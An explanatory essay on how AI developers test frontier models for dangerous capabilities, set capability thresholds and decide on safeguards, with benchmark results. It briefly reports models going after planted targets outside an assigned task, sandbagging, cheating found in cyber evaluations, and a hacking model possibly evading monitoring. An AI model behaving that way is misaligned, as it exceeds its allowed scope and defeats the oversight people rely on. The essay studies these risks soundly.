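# Testing AI models for dangerous capabilities and deciding what to restrict or remove

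## Why measure a capability before restricting it?

The companies that build the most capable AI models test them for abilities that could contribute to severe harm, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon or breaking into well-defended computers. They use the results to decide whether to release a model, who may use it, what safeguards to add and, less often, whether to remove some of its knowledge. The practice took shape in 2023. It is difficult largely because these abilities are often also useful.

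Computer security gives a clear example. In April 2026 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose language model that had turned out to be very good at finding and exploiting software flaws. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a test on the part of the Firefox browser that runs JavaScript. An earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, had found flaws there but turned them into working exploits (code that takes advantage of a flaw) only twice in several hundred attempts. When the team reran the experiment with Mythos Preview, it produced 181 working exploits. Carlini and colleagues say that the improvements that made the model better at patching flaws also made it better at attacking. A working exploit helps someone repairing software judge how serious a flaw is, but an attacker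 can use the same exploit to do harm.

According to Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026), Anthropic gave Mythos to a handpicked group of technology and cybersecurity companies instead of releasing it to the public. It wanted them to start fixing important systems before comparable models became common.

### Capability, propensity and risk

A *dangerous capability* is an ability that could contribute to severe harm if someone misused the model or if the model acted against instructions. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) lists nine, including cyber-offence, weapons acquisition, manipulation and a model's ability to copy itself and keep itself running. The paper focuses on harm on the scale of tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Many of these abilities are *dual-use*, meaning that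 they have both legitimate and harmful uses.

What a model can do differs from what it tends to do, its *propensity*, and a more capable model can be less inclined to misbehave. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) compares the company's older GPT-5.6 Sol with the newer Astra, which is much better at writing exploits. In a simulated hacking exercise, OpenAI planted tempting targets outside the assigned task. GPT-5.6 Sol, with its usual safeguards switched off, went after them in 56% of the tests. Astra never did, though the result might differ under other conditions.

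*Risk* is the harm that is likely once people have the model. It depends on who gets access, what protections are in place and how well the rest of the world can cope. *Residual risk* is what remains after the protections, and *marginal risk* is what a model adds when comparable models already exist.

Shevlane and colleagues propose that developers treat a model as highly dangerous if its capabilities would be sufficient to cause extreme harm, assuming that someone misuses it or that it misbehaves. The assumption is deliberately strict, because good behaviour in a test offers little reassurance if a determined user can prompt the model into behaving badly.

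Testing for a capability starts from a *threat model*, a step-by-step account of how a particular actor could use a model, or how a model could act, to cause a particular harm. Testers then look for the abilities that account depends on. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a report from an industry body, gives laboratory skill as an example. If experts think poor laboratory technique is what stops novices from making a biological weapon, testers check whether a model can guide a novice through the procedures. Testers measure *uplift*, which is how much more a person can achieve with the model than with the tools already available.

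A careless test will understate what a model can do, so testers use *elicitation*, which means drawing out the model's full ability with better prompts, tools, repeated attempts or further training. They compare the result with a *capability threshold*, the level of ability at which the developer says stronger safeguards are needed. *Ruling out* a capability means concluding from the evidence that the model is below that level. Developers usually publish the outcome in a *system card*, a report that accompanies the model and covers its tests, risks and protections.

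### Restricting a capability and removing it

A *safeguard* is any measure that keeps an existing capability from causing harm. Developers train models to refuse certain requests. They run *classifiers*, smaller programs that sort text or a model's internal signals into harmful and harmless. They also limit access, sometimes through *trusted access* programmes that give vetted users capabilities withheld from others. The capability stays in the model under all of these measures, so the developer can loosen the restriction later or vary it by user. However, an attacker who gets past the safeguard or steals the model can use the full capability.

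A developer can try to remove a dangerous ability by leaving hazardous material out of the training text (*data filtering*) or by changing a trained model so that it no longer has certain knowledge or skills (*unlearning*). If this works, someone who steals the model cannot unlock the ability, but defenders cannot use it either. Anderljung and Hazell also point out in *Preventing Harms From AI Misuse* that people who can download and modify a model may be able to restore removed capabilities. Removal looks especially awkward for a skill like that of Mythos Preview, because the skill grew out of general improvements in coding and reasoning that are worth keeping.

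Testing is useful in both approaches. *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI*, an August 2026 survey by the AI governance research centre GovAI, counts evaluation before release as a safeguard in its own right because the results shape the conditions of release and the design of the other safeguards.

### The case for measuring first

Restrictions meant to prevent misuse also hinder legitimate users, a problem that *Protecting Society from AI Misuse* (Anderljung and Hazell, 2023) calls the "Misuse-Use Tradeoff". For example, a rule that stops a language model from producing any text about violence will block some harmful material, but it will also hinder novelists and the people who study their books. The more a restriction targets a general ability rather than a specific harmful act, the more legitimate use it tends to block. OpenAI warned Astra users that its checks might slow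 or stop legitimate tasks, including defensive security work and some tasks with no obvious connection to security. The size of these effects is much less clear, and the paper leaves empirical estimates of the tradeoff to future research.

A restriction blocks less legitimate work when it targets a specific ability, so the developer needs to know which ability to target. A developer who has established that a model can write exploits for undiscovered flaws can block that and still allow ordinary code review. One who only suspects that the model is "good at security" has to choose between blocking the whole field and blocking nothing.

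Developers cannot learn what a model can do from its design documents, because general-purpose training produces abilities that nobody set out to create. Carlini and colleagues say that Anthropic did not explicitly train Mythos Preview to exploit software. A month earlier, the company had written that its best model at the time was far better at finding and fixing flaws than at exploiting them. That was true of the earlier model but a poor guide to Mythos Preview. Abilities can also go unnoticed in a finished model. Shevlane and colleagues note that GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, had existed for many months before researchers showed that prompting it to reason in steps made it significantly better. Tests on smaller models give some warning of what a larger one will do, but some abilities appear only in larger models.

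If all three points hold, a developer who wants to restrict the right thing without unacceptable downsides has to measure capabilities, and repeat the measurements with each new model and each substantial improvement in how people use it. This argument is about choosing restrictions well and gives no reason to treat an untested model as harmless. The main objection concerns this point.

### The objection that proof comes too late

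*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific synthesis with contributions from over 100 experts, describes an "evidence dilemma" in which models improve quickly while evidence about their risks emerges slowly. Acting too early can entrench measures that do not work, and waiting for conclusive data can leave society exposed. Anyone more worried about waiting too long will want some restrictions to apply by default until the developer shows that it is safe to lift them.

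There are good reasons to restrict a capability before tests prove it dangerous. Once a developer has published a model for anyone to download, it cannot recall the copies, whatever later tests find. Testing has also become less dependable. Bengio and colleagues report that models more often distinguish a test from real use, which raises the possibility of *sandbagging*, a model's deliberate underperformance in a test. And conclusive evidence may not arrive. Holden Karnofsky's *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), an essay by the person who led the latest rewriting of Anthropic's safety policy, gives an example. In May 2025 Anthropic switched on stronger protections because it could no longer make a good enough argument that the risk of helping novices produce chemical and biological weapons was low. More than nine months later, after work that included a well-resourced randomised trial,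 the company still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. If it had required proof before restricting, those protections would have stayed off throughout.

The objection seems plainly right for some systems. Anderljung and Hazell think that no one should build or release a system designed to cause harm, and carefully measuring its abilities would add little. General-purpose models are harder because someone must still choose what to restrict by default, and a broader restriction stops more ordinary work.

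In practice, developers have partly accepted this objection by applying safeguards when they cannot rule a capability out, without waiting to confirm it. Bengio and colleagues note that several companies did this in 2025, when tests before release could not exclude the possibility that new models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that, based on evaluations a few days old, it could not rule out that its unfinished model Astra had reached the highest level of cyber capability in its policy. OpenAI tightened its security controls and paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet them. On 1 September, it announced that Astra had reached that level. Developers can also add a *safety buffer*, a margin between the test result that triggers action and the threshold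 itself, to allow for capability growth between tests and for test error.

This reply shifts the burden of proof, but it still depends on tests. It offers no protection against a capability that nobody thought to test for. Shevlane and colleagues list such unknown threats among the limits of evaluation, along with the danger that people will trust a reassuring result too much. Over time, as tests can rule out less, more models will be restricted because of doubt alone.

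### Who pays for a mistake

A developer can miss a danger or restrict something needlessly. A missed danger mostly harms outsiders, such as the owners of attacked computers or the victims of a weapon, who may never have used the model and had no say in its release. A needless restriction harms customers, researchers and defenders, and indirectly everyone whose software stays unrepaired for longer.

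It can be hard to tell afterwards which mistake, if either, a developer made. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* relays an argument some critics made about the April 2026 decision: OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of security tests, and GPT-5.5's launch led to no catastrophe. If the two models were equally capable, Anthropic may have kept a useful tool from many defenders for little benefit. But one uneventful launch is weak evidence, because safeguards may have prevented harm and break-ins can take a long time to discover.

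The two groups also differ in how easily they make themselves heard. Karnofsky mentions customers who complain about classifiers that block harmless work and ask for exemptions, while the future victims of a missed danger make no such complaints. That is one reason to write down what a given test result will lead to before a product is waiting and a customer is asking for it.

### How safety frameworks spread

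"Model evaluation for extreme risks", published in May 2023 by Shevlane and colleagues, was an early and influential proposal to tie tests to decisions. The group included researchers from Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic, universities and non-profits. ARC Evals, which later became the independent evaluator METR, had already tested OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude before their wider release to see whether they could spread on their own. The paper proposed that such results should inform, or even bind, decisions about whether to continue training, whether and how to release a model, what to report and how tightly to guard the model.

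METR worked with Karnofsky that year to turn this into a kind of company policy, now usually called a *safety framework*, a published document in which a developer links capability thresholds to tests, safeguards and decisions. Karnofsky recalls wanting to push companies to build protections in time and to try out rules that governments might later adopt. A voluntary industry-wide pause was never a core aim. Anthropic published the first framework on 19 September 2023, according to the changelog in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026). OpenAI published its own that December.

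At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to publish policies of this sort, and four more joined later. By December 2025 twelve had done so, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), including Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Amazon, Naver in South Korea and G42 in the United Arab Emirates. METR did not count similar documents from IBM and Samsung. All twelve policies describe safeguards for release, but METR found capability thresholds in only nine, conditions for halting development in eight, and an intention to elicit a model's full abilities in seven. The policies refer to keeping risk at an acceptable level, but METR's March 2025 edition notes that there is no consensus on what that level is.

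Williams and Freund's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* recounts how lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union have since drawn on these documents. It also describes how Anthropic, which started the practice, weakened its own policy in February 2026. The company dropped its commitment to pause development if it could not put adequate protections in place, arguing that pausing alone would let less careful competitors take the lead. The *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), a report card from the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, credits Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI with adding detail to their frameworks at about the same time, as American and European legal deadlines approached. It also concludes that the frameworks have "weak teeth", since they sometimes lack numerical thresholds, genuinely independent audits or a clear statement of who decides.

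## How do developers decide which capabilities count as dangerous?

To set a capability threshold, developers first choose a harm severe enough to plan for and write a threat model for it. They then identify the step that currently stops most people who might try to cause that harm, and ask what a model would have to be able to do to remove that obstacle. The threshold describes that ability. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) gives a condensed version of this method, defining "Critical Capability Levels" as the smallest sets of abilities a model would need to bring about severe harm along the main foreseeable paths.

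### From a harm to a threshold

Developers start from different definitions of harm. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines a harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or does hundreds of billions of dollars of economic damage. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) covers catastrophic risks, meaning the worst potential harms, such as existential threats or "fundamental destabilization of global systems". Google DeepMind distinguishes severe harm from significant harm but gives no figure for either.

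Biological weapons show how the steps fit together. Suppose the harm is a deliberate release of a pathogen that kills thousands of people. Developers have to specify who is attempting it, because different people are likely to fail at different stages. Here, the actor is a small group with some scientific education but no specialist training. The group must choose an agent, obtain it, produce enough of it and release it, and the attempt can fail at any stage. Much general information is already public, and experts may judge that the group would most likely fail in the laboratory, because its members cannot tell sound instructions from bad ones or work out why a procedure went wrong. In that case, the dangerous capability is doing both of these things as well as an experienced colleague could. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company publishes to comply with American and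 European law, gives the similar example of advice that is comparable to talking with subject-matter experts and good enough for successful troubleshooting.

OpenAI bases its High threshold for biology and chemistry on uplift, which it calls "meaningful counterfactual assistance". A model reaches the threshold if it gives novices enough uplift to make a known biological or chemical threat. OpenAI counts anyone with basic technical training in a relevant field as a novice.

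A team with millions of dollars and several recent PhDs from leading universities does not need help with laboratory technique, but it probably lacks one of the few people in the world who could design a new weapon. Anthropic bases its threshold for novel weapons on this shortage. A model reaches the threshold if such a team could use the model to do the whole job, from design to dissemination, when it would otherwise have to recruit one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists. The weapon must be capable of consequences comparable to those of COVID-19 or worse.

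Developers do not set a threshold for every danger they consider. For nuclear weapons, OpenAI points out that much of the necessary expertise is classified and an attacker also needs fissile material and specialised equipment. A model's explanations do not supply any of these. OpenAI therefore concentrates its safeguards on biological and chemical threats and continues to research nuclear ones with national security agencies.

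Choosing which obstacle to base a threshold on is the least reliable step. Few people have attempted biological attacks, and fewer have succeeded, so experts have little evidence about what stops others. If they pick the wrong obstacle, a model could cross the threshold without making an attack any likelier, or stay below it while removing the barrier that mattered. Even if they pick the right one, a group with excellent advice can still fail to get materials or can attract police attention. Crossing a threshold is a reason to add protection, but it is far from a prediction that an attack will follow.

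### Which areas get a threshold at all

OpenAI applies five criteria before it sets thresholds for an area. The ability must have a plausible causal path to the harm, and tests must be able to track the ability closely. The harm must be severe, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. It must also be "net new", meaning nobody could have caused it at the same scale or cost with the tools of 2021. Biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement currently meet all five criteria.

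Requiring good tests is practical, but an ability can fail that requirement for reasons unrelated to how dangerous it is. OpenAI keeps a second list, its "Research Categories", for abilities that need more study or that would mainly weaken the protections against other risks. The list includes sandbagging and the ability to undermine safeguards. Abilities on it have no High or Critical levels of their own, though OpenAI has planned some responses to them.

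OpenAI removed persuasion from its main list in April 2025 because it decided that persuasion did not fit the criteria. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, found this unconvincing. The first version of the framework had a Critical level for a model that could persuade almost anyone to act on a belief against their own interest. Mowshowitz grants that much of the response to such a model has to come from society, but does not think that this excuses its developer. Google DeepMind, by contrast, has a critical level for harmful manipulation, which it labels exploratory. A model reaches this level if it can systematically and substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes contexts, and this could reasonably be expected to cause additional severe harm. Both companies have a point, because manipulation on that scale would clearly matter and nobody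 yet has a good way to measure it before release.

### The thresholds in force

OpenAI sets two levels for each of its areas. A model at the High level makes existing routes to severe harm significantly easier and needs safeguards before release. A model at the Critical level opens a new route to severe harm, with no ready precedent, and needs safeguards even during development. Google DeepMind has critical levels and, since April 2026, lower "Tracked Capability Levels" for significant but not severe harm. Anthropic has four thresholds. The table shortens the main wording.

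| Area | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known biological and chemical weapons | High: meaningful help for novices to create known threats | Significant help for people with basic technical backgrounds to make or obtain, and deploy, potentially catastrophic weapons | Critical: help for actors with low to medium resources that adds expected harm at severe scale. The level also covers nuclear and radiological threats |
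| Novel biological and chemical weapons | Critical: an expert can develop a highly dangerous new threat, or the model completes the production cycle of a regulated or new biological threat without human intervention | The model replaces the scarce specialists whom a well-resourced team would need | No separate level |
| Cybersecurity | High: removes bottlenecks to large-scale attacks. Critical: finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems, or plans and carries out novel attacks from a general goal | None | Critical: enough help with high-impact attacks to add expected harm at severe scale |
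| AI research | High: equivalent to a strong mid-career engineer as assistant to every researcher. Critical: fully automated AI research | The model could replace all the company's research staff, or AI progress doubles in speed | Critical: AI progress accelerates substantially, or the model fully automates any Google team working on AI capabilities |
| Models acting against instructions | Research list only | Widely trusted systems that could plausibly carry out sabotage with irreversible effects on the odds of a global catastrophe | Tracked: enough stealth and awareness of its situation that the company cannot rule out serious loss of human control |

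Unlike the others, Anthropic's threshold for misaligned systems, meaning systems that pursue goals their developers did not intend, depends partly on how people use the model. A system meets the threshold when people rely on it heavily and give it extensive access to sensitive assets, and it also has a moderate capacity for independent action and subterfuge. The same model could therefore meet the threshold in one organization but not in another. Anthropic expects the threshold to apply first inside AI companies, where a model could interfere with the training of its successors or with the evidence about their safety.

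None of the three companies gives a number for how much help with a weapon is too much. OpenAI asks whether the assistance is "meaningful", and Anthropic asks whether a model can "significantly help". Google DeepMind ties the amount to whether the consequences would be "severe", which is also imprecise. If a model doubled a novice's chance of success from one in a thousand to one in five hundred, two careful readers could disagree about whether the help was significant.

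OpenAI's definition requires the novice only to create the threat, while Anthropic's requires the novice to make or obtain a weapon and deploy it. On a literal reading, a model that helped only with production could reach OpenAI's High level but remain below Anthropic's first threshold.

Developers agree more on the need for a fixed point of comparison. OpenAI compares a novice's prospects with those of someone who has the tools available in 2021. Google DeepMind uses a world without generative AI. For novel weapons, Anthropic suggests a world with access only to the best models of 2023. If developers compared each model only with the one before, many small improvements could add up to a large one without any model crossing a threshold.

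### How fast is too fast?

The thresholds for AI research are more quantitative than the others. Developers worry about this capability because AI that speeds up AI research could bring on every other dangerous capability sooner, perhaps before anyone has prepared for it. Anthropic considers its threshold met if its models could replace its entire research and engineering staff at no more than about five times the cost. It also considers the threshold met if AI development reaches "double the rate of progress", the cause is plausibly, in large part, the automation of research, and the trend looks likely to produce even greater acceleration if it continues.

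Doubling the rate of progress here means making as much progress in one year as the baseline rate would produce in two. In Anthropic's example, developers in a normal year use three times as much computing power, and better algorithms make each unit of it three times as effective, for a ninefold gain. Two such years multiply to 9 × 9, so a doubled rate means an 81-fold gain in a single year. Doubling researchers' productivity would not necessarily achieve this, because twice the input to research does not reliably produce twice the output. The new rate must be double both the rate Anthropic would have expected without significant AI contributions and the fastest rate it has seen, without them, over at least three model generations.

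OpenAI's Critical level calls for a much larger acceleration. One way to meet it is to produce a generation's worth of improvement, such as the step from OpenAI's o1 model to o3, in a fifth of the time equivalent progress took in 2024, and to sustain that pace for several months. In Anthropic's example, a fivefold speed-up would mean a gain of 9^5, or about 59,000-fold, in a year. The two baselines differ, so the comparison is loose, but a company could pass Anthropic's threshold long before OpenAI's. The other way to reach the Critical level, a "superhuman research-scientist agent", has no speed requirement. Google DeepMind requires only that progress accelerate "substantially" from historical rates.

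All the measures of speed detect acceleration only once it is under way or clearly expected, when there is already less time to prepare. OpenAI acknowledges this by calling its speed measure a lagging indicator and the superhuman agent a leading one.

### Does cyber capability belong among catastrophic risks?

The developers in the table disagree most sharply about cyber capabilities. OpenAI has two cyber levels, Google DeepMind has one, and Anthropic's policy has none. Yet Anthropic's best-known decision to withhold a model from the public, Mythos Preview in April 2026, was about hacking.

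Anthropic does treat cyberattacks as a serious danger elsewhere. The separate framework it published to comply with California's frontier AI law covers cyber offence as well as weapons, sabotage and loss of control. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*, the company's proposal for regulation lists large-scale discovery of software vulnerabilities as one of four categories of catastrophic risk. The proposal cites Mythos Preview, which found thousands of high-severity flaws in every major operating system and browser, as evidence that the risks are real.

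A reasonable argument for ranking cyber capability below biological weapons is that software can be repaired and restored from backups, and the model that finds a flaw can help fix it. Google DeepMind uses a version of this argument to recommend moderate security for models at its cyber level. It expects automated defence and social adaptation to reduce the damage if someone steals such a model, and thinks stricter measures would probably slow innovation too much.

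The case for counting hacking as a dangerous capability rests on the scale of possible attacks and on what the attacked systems do. OpenAI's Critical level describes a model that could compromise many well-defended critical systems without human help, and OpenAI warns in its framework that a single actor could cause a catastrophe by hacking military or industrial systems. A model with strong hacking skills and enough independence could also get past the monitoring and isolation that OpenAI relies on to manage all the other risks, a danger that biological weapons do not pose.

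This second argument seems strong enough to justify a threshold, regardless of how much damage ordinary cybercrime is likely to do. Anthropic can reasonably reply that it wants its main policy to stay focused on the few worst outcomes, but its own proposal for regulation includes cyber capability in that group. Because the policy omits cyber capability, outsiders have no stated threshold in the area where the company has imposed its most visible restriction.

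### Starting from an acceptable level of risk

If a capability threshold followed from the harm it is meant to prevent, a smaller harm should produce a lower threshold. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers incidents that cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, while its *Preparedness Framework* covers those that cause thousands of casualties or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Yet the top two tiers for biology and cybersecurity in the *Frontier Governance Framework* repeat the *Preparedness Framework*'s High and Critical levels almost word for word. Either the same thresholds happen to suit both scales of harm, or the link between harm and threshold is looser than the method suggests.

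*Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* (Leonie Koessler, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung, 2024) examines a more direct approach, the *risk threshold*, which defines how much risk is too much. For example, it might limit how far a model may raise the probability of a given amount of damage. A capability threshold is instead defined by what the model can do. In principle, a developer can decide how much risk is acceptable and then work out which capabilities would exceed that limit.

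An illustrative example shows how this works. Suppose that 100 people a year try to carry out a certain kind of attack and that each has a 0.1% chance of success. The expected number of successful attacks is the number of attempts multiplied by the chance of success:

- without the model, 100 × 0.001 = 0.1 a year, or one attack every ten years on average;
- with a model that raises each person's chance to 1%, 100 × 0.01 = 1 a year.

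The model adds 0.9 expected attacks a year. Suppose society will accept an increase of at most 0.1. With 100 attempts a year, the chance of success can then rise from 0.1% to at most 0.2%. The capability threshold should therefore describe a model that doubles an attacker's chance of success, and the model in this example far exceeds that threshold.

Nobody can measure most of the inputs to this calculation well. People who plan attacks hide what they are doing, and many give up before anyone notices, so the figure of 100 attempts would be a guess. That number might also change once people hear that a model can help them. Successful attacks are too rare to show whether the starting chance of success is 0.1% or 0.01%. Trials can measure how much a model helps people with harmless tasks that resemble parts of the work. This gives some evidence about the rise from 0.1% to 1%, but someone still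 has to estimate from the results how likely a real attempt is to succeed. The example also leaves out how many people each attack would kill, which could vary more than any of the other numbers.

A developer can say something about how much a model helps attackers without knowing how many attackers there are. Even if only 10 people a year try, the expected number of attacks still rises tenfold, from 0.01 to 0.1. This is a good reason to word thresholds in terms of uplift. However, the tenfold figure does not show whether the resulting risk is tolerable, because ten times a negligible risk may still be negligible.

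Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung conclude that risk thresholds are more principled than capability thresholds but harder to evaluate reliably. They recommend that companies use risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds and, for now, base decisions mainly on the capability thresholds. They also think regulators should explore setting risk thresholds themselves, because regulators are more legitimate judges of how much risk the public should bear. This division of labour makes sense as long as companies do use risk thresholds in this way and show their calculations, because outsiders can see from even a rough calculation which assumption to dispute.

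The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for signatories to set "clear and measurable thresholds" of acceptable risk for each systemic risk they identify, according to a passage reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025). The companies' main frameworks mostly use qualitative terms instead. OpenAI wants safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk, Google DeepMind wants an "acceptable level", and Anthropic recommends that developers make a "strong argument" for safety.

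### Specialised tools and general yardsticks

These thresholds suit general-purpose models that anyone can question in plain language, but they fit specialised biological AI tools badly. A model trained on protein or genetic sequences may be no use to a novice, because using it and interpreting its output take scientific training. It is more relevant to ask what the model lets a trained person do that was previously out of reach. RAND, an American policy research organisation, has an if-then scheme for such tools, in which a tool that can do a specified thing should have a specified protection. The scheme applies the logic of a safety framework to one kind of tool at a time. It may be harder to enforce, since many of these tools come from academic groups that publish them openly and have no safety framework of their own.

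Lawmakers often use a cruder proxy, the amount of computation used to train a model. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, and California's frontier AI law applies above 10²⁶. Developers can estimate this figure before training begins, without judging whether the model could help with weapons or hacking. But it is a poor measure of what the model has learned, and the same amount of computation produces more capable models as algorithms improve. If algorithms became three times as efficient every year, as in Anthropic's example, developers could match today's 10²⁵-operation model in two years with about a ninth of the computation. A specialised biological tool can be worrying at a small fraction of either limit. Compute is therefore best used to decide which models to examine more closely.

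In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed a different measure for setting industry-wide limits. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* that Pachocki wants companies to share a metric called perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text (lower is better). Perplexity is closer to ability than compute is, because it is a property of the finished model, but it does not show whether a model is better at chemistry or at writing fiction.

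A week later, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman argued in *People must remain in control of the future* for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. According to Constantin's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026), the proposal would require developers to have safeguards before each increase in capability. Such general limits could guard against dangers for which nobody has written a threat model, but they would also hold back harmless and valuable abilities.

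### Vague definitions and moving lines

Critics of capability thresholds complain that the definitions are too vague to bind anyone and that companies rewrite them as their models get close. The first complaint is largely correct. The person who decides how many systems count as "many" and what makes assistance "meaningful" usually works for the company that wants to release the model. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary on the latest version, welcomes the new tracked levels but notes that the framework still relies on internal judgement with limited external accountability. Anthropic acknowledges that it cannot yet specify in advance, in highly specific detail, which evaluations will determine whether a model has crossed a threshold, and that one developer's idea of a good risk assessment may differ greatly from another's.

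Most of the evidence for the second complaint comes from the changelog in Anthropic's policy. The original 2023 policy had a threshold for autonomous replication, a model's ability to spread and sustain itself. In October 2024 Anthropic downgraded this to a "checkpoint", which would prompt more testing and faster preparation but would no longer trigger stronger safeguards automatically. The same update added a threshold for AI research. In March 2025 Anthropic split that threshold in two and dropped a commitment to define the tests for each safety level before building models at the level below. It revised the AI research threshold again in April and July 2026, and the threshold for novel weapons in May 2026.

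The usual defence of these revisions is that the early definitions were guesses. In 2023 nobody had seen a model with these abilities, and a company that kept to a bad guess would spend its effort on the wrong danger. Anthropic explains its replication threshold in a similar way, saying that it wanted some threshold in place while it developed a better sense of the threats, and later concluded that the abilities it had first described did not warrant the stronger safeguards. Revisions can also tighten a policy. Google DeepMind added tracked levels to cover less severe harms, and in the same update raised the recommended security for its biological, cyber and manipulation levels.

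The defence is weaker for the research threshold. In July 2026 Anthropic decided that it would not count the threshold as crossed if AI tools were making progress dramatically faster than it would otherwise be, but the overall pace stayed constant or slowed. Its reasoning is coherent, because the threshold is meant to catch runaway acceleration, and the trend may continue unchanged if other factors slow research as much as AI speeds it up. But the change excludes a situation in which AI is already doing a great deal of the work, and Anthropic was revising a threshold that would constrain its own conduct. Anthropic says that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". Outsiders could judge such changes more easily if developers stated, with every revision, whether any current model would have crossed the old threshold.

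OpenAI's experience with Astra partly answers the critics. On 7 August 2026, the company announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability. Eleven days later, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), it promised to revise the *Preparedness Framework* to better reflect future models, which resembled the pattern the critics describe. But when OpenAI placed Astra at the Critical level on 1 September, it used the same two conditions for that level that it had published in April 2025.

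*Preparedness Framework* version 2 was much less definite about the required response. It required OpenAI to halt further development at the Critical level until it had specified adequate safeguards, but did not describe them. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a forum post about that version, had already pointed out this gap. OpenAI therefore had to work out which safeguards would be adequate when it already had a model that needed them.

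## What tests show that a model has a dangerous capability?

A threshold such as "meaningful" help for novices describes an ability in words, so testers need tasks that give evidence of whether a model has it. Question sets cost the least, automated tasks in which the model uses tools cost more, and assessments by human experts cost the most. According to the Frontier Model Forum, automated tests run quickly but often miss part of what a model can do, while work that involves experts takes longer and gives better evidence about real-world risk.

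Simple tests are sometimes enough. If a new model scores consistently lower on biology questions than an older one that the developer judged safe to release, the developer may not need to test it further. A company's most capable model has no stronger predecessor to compare it with, so testers check whether it removes a particular obstacle to an attack, or they simulate a large part of the attack from start to finish.

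### Question sets

The Virology Capabilities Test comes from SecureBio, a non-profit that studies catastrophic biological risks. Virologists wrote and reviewed its 322 questions about troubleshooting laboratory experiments. Each question describes a laboratory situation, sometimes with an image, and offers four to ten statements about it. The model earns credit only if it picks every true statement and no false one, so a random answer has about a 6% chance of being right with four statements and about a 0.1% chance with ten.

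The 36 virology experts who took the test averaged 22.1%. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra scored 55.8%. OpenAI treats any score above 31%, roughly that of an expert at the 80th percentile, as a warning sign. It also uses three other question sets. All four are about troubleshooting, because OpenAI thinks practical laboratory know-how is one of the main things novices lack.

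| Test | Questions | OpenAI's warning mark | Astra's score | Astra's score if refusals count as correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 322 | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| ProtocolQA (errors in published procedures) | 108 | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Tacit knowledge (things people learn only by doing the work) | 60 | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| TroubleshootingBench (errors in unpublished procedures) | 156 | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

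Astra passes the mark on three of the four tests when refusals count as correct, and OpenAI treats it as High in biology as a precaution. This evidence is weakened by OpenAI's view that two of those three tests may now be too easy to tell strong models apart. But Astra did better on unpublished procedures than on published ones, the opposite of what one would expect if it were mostly repeating text from its training.

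Even a perfect score would not by itself show that a model could help a novice succeed in the lab. Each question gives the model the relevant details, but a novice may not know which details matter or how to describe them. The novice also has to carry out the model's advice. Only trials with human participants directly test whether novices can do these things.

OpenAI tests for the Critical level in biology, which concerns experts creating new threats, by asking a model to predict the results of real experiments. The experiments use stand-ins that pose little danger, such as viruses that infect only bacteria. Astra scored below the threshold on all four tests. The thresholds are tentative. OpenAI says that three of them were difficult to set and are based partly on a survey of 14 outside experts.

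### Tasks with tools

In an agentic test, the model receives a goal, a computer and some software. It runs a command, uses the output to choose its next step, and continues until it succeeds or uses up its budget. This comes closer to a real attack than answering questions does, because the model has to find and correct its own mistakes. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, has run such tests since 2023. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, found that models completed apprentice-level cyber tasks half the time on average, up from just over 10% in early 2024.

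Automatic scoring works well in computer security because a break-in either succeeds or fails. ExploitGym, a public benchmark that OpenAI uses, has 869 challenges. Each gives the model a known flaw in a piece of software, which it must use to take control of a target machine and find a secret string of characters. A second AI model checks that the first model used the intended flaw. This check matters because AISI found cheating in all of its own cyber evaluations.

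Benchmarks that look alike can measure different things. ExploitGym gives no credit for partial progress. ExploitBench, another public benchmark, awards up to 16 marks for each flaw and combines the results of five attempts. noze's *GPT-6 Astra* lists scores for Astra of 42.4% on ExploitGym and 100% on ExploitBench. Either score alone would give a badly skewed idea of the model.

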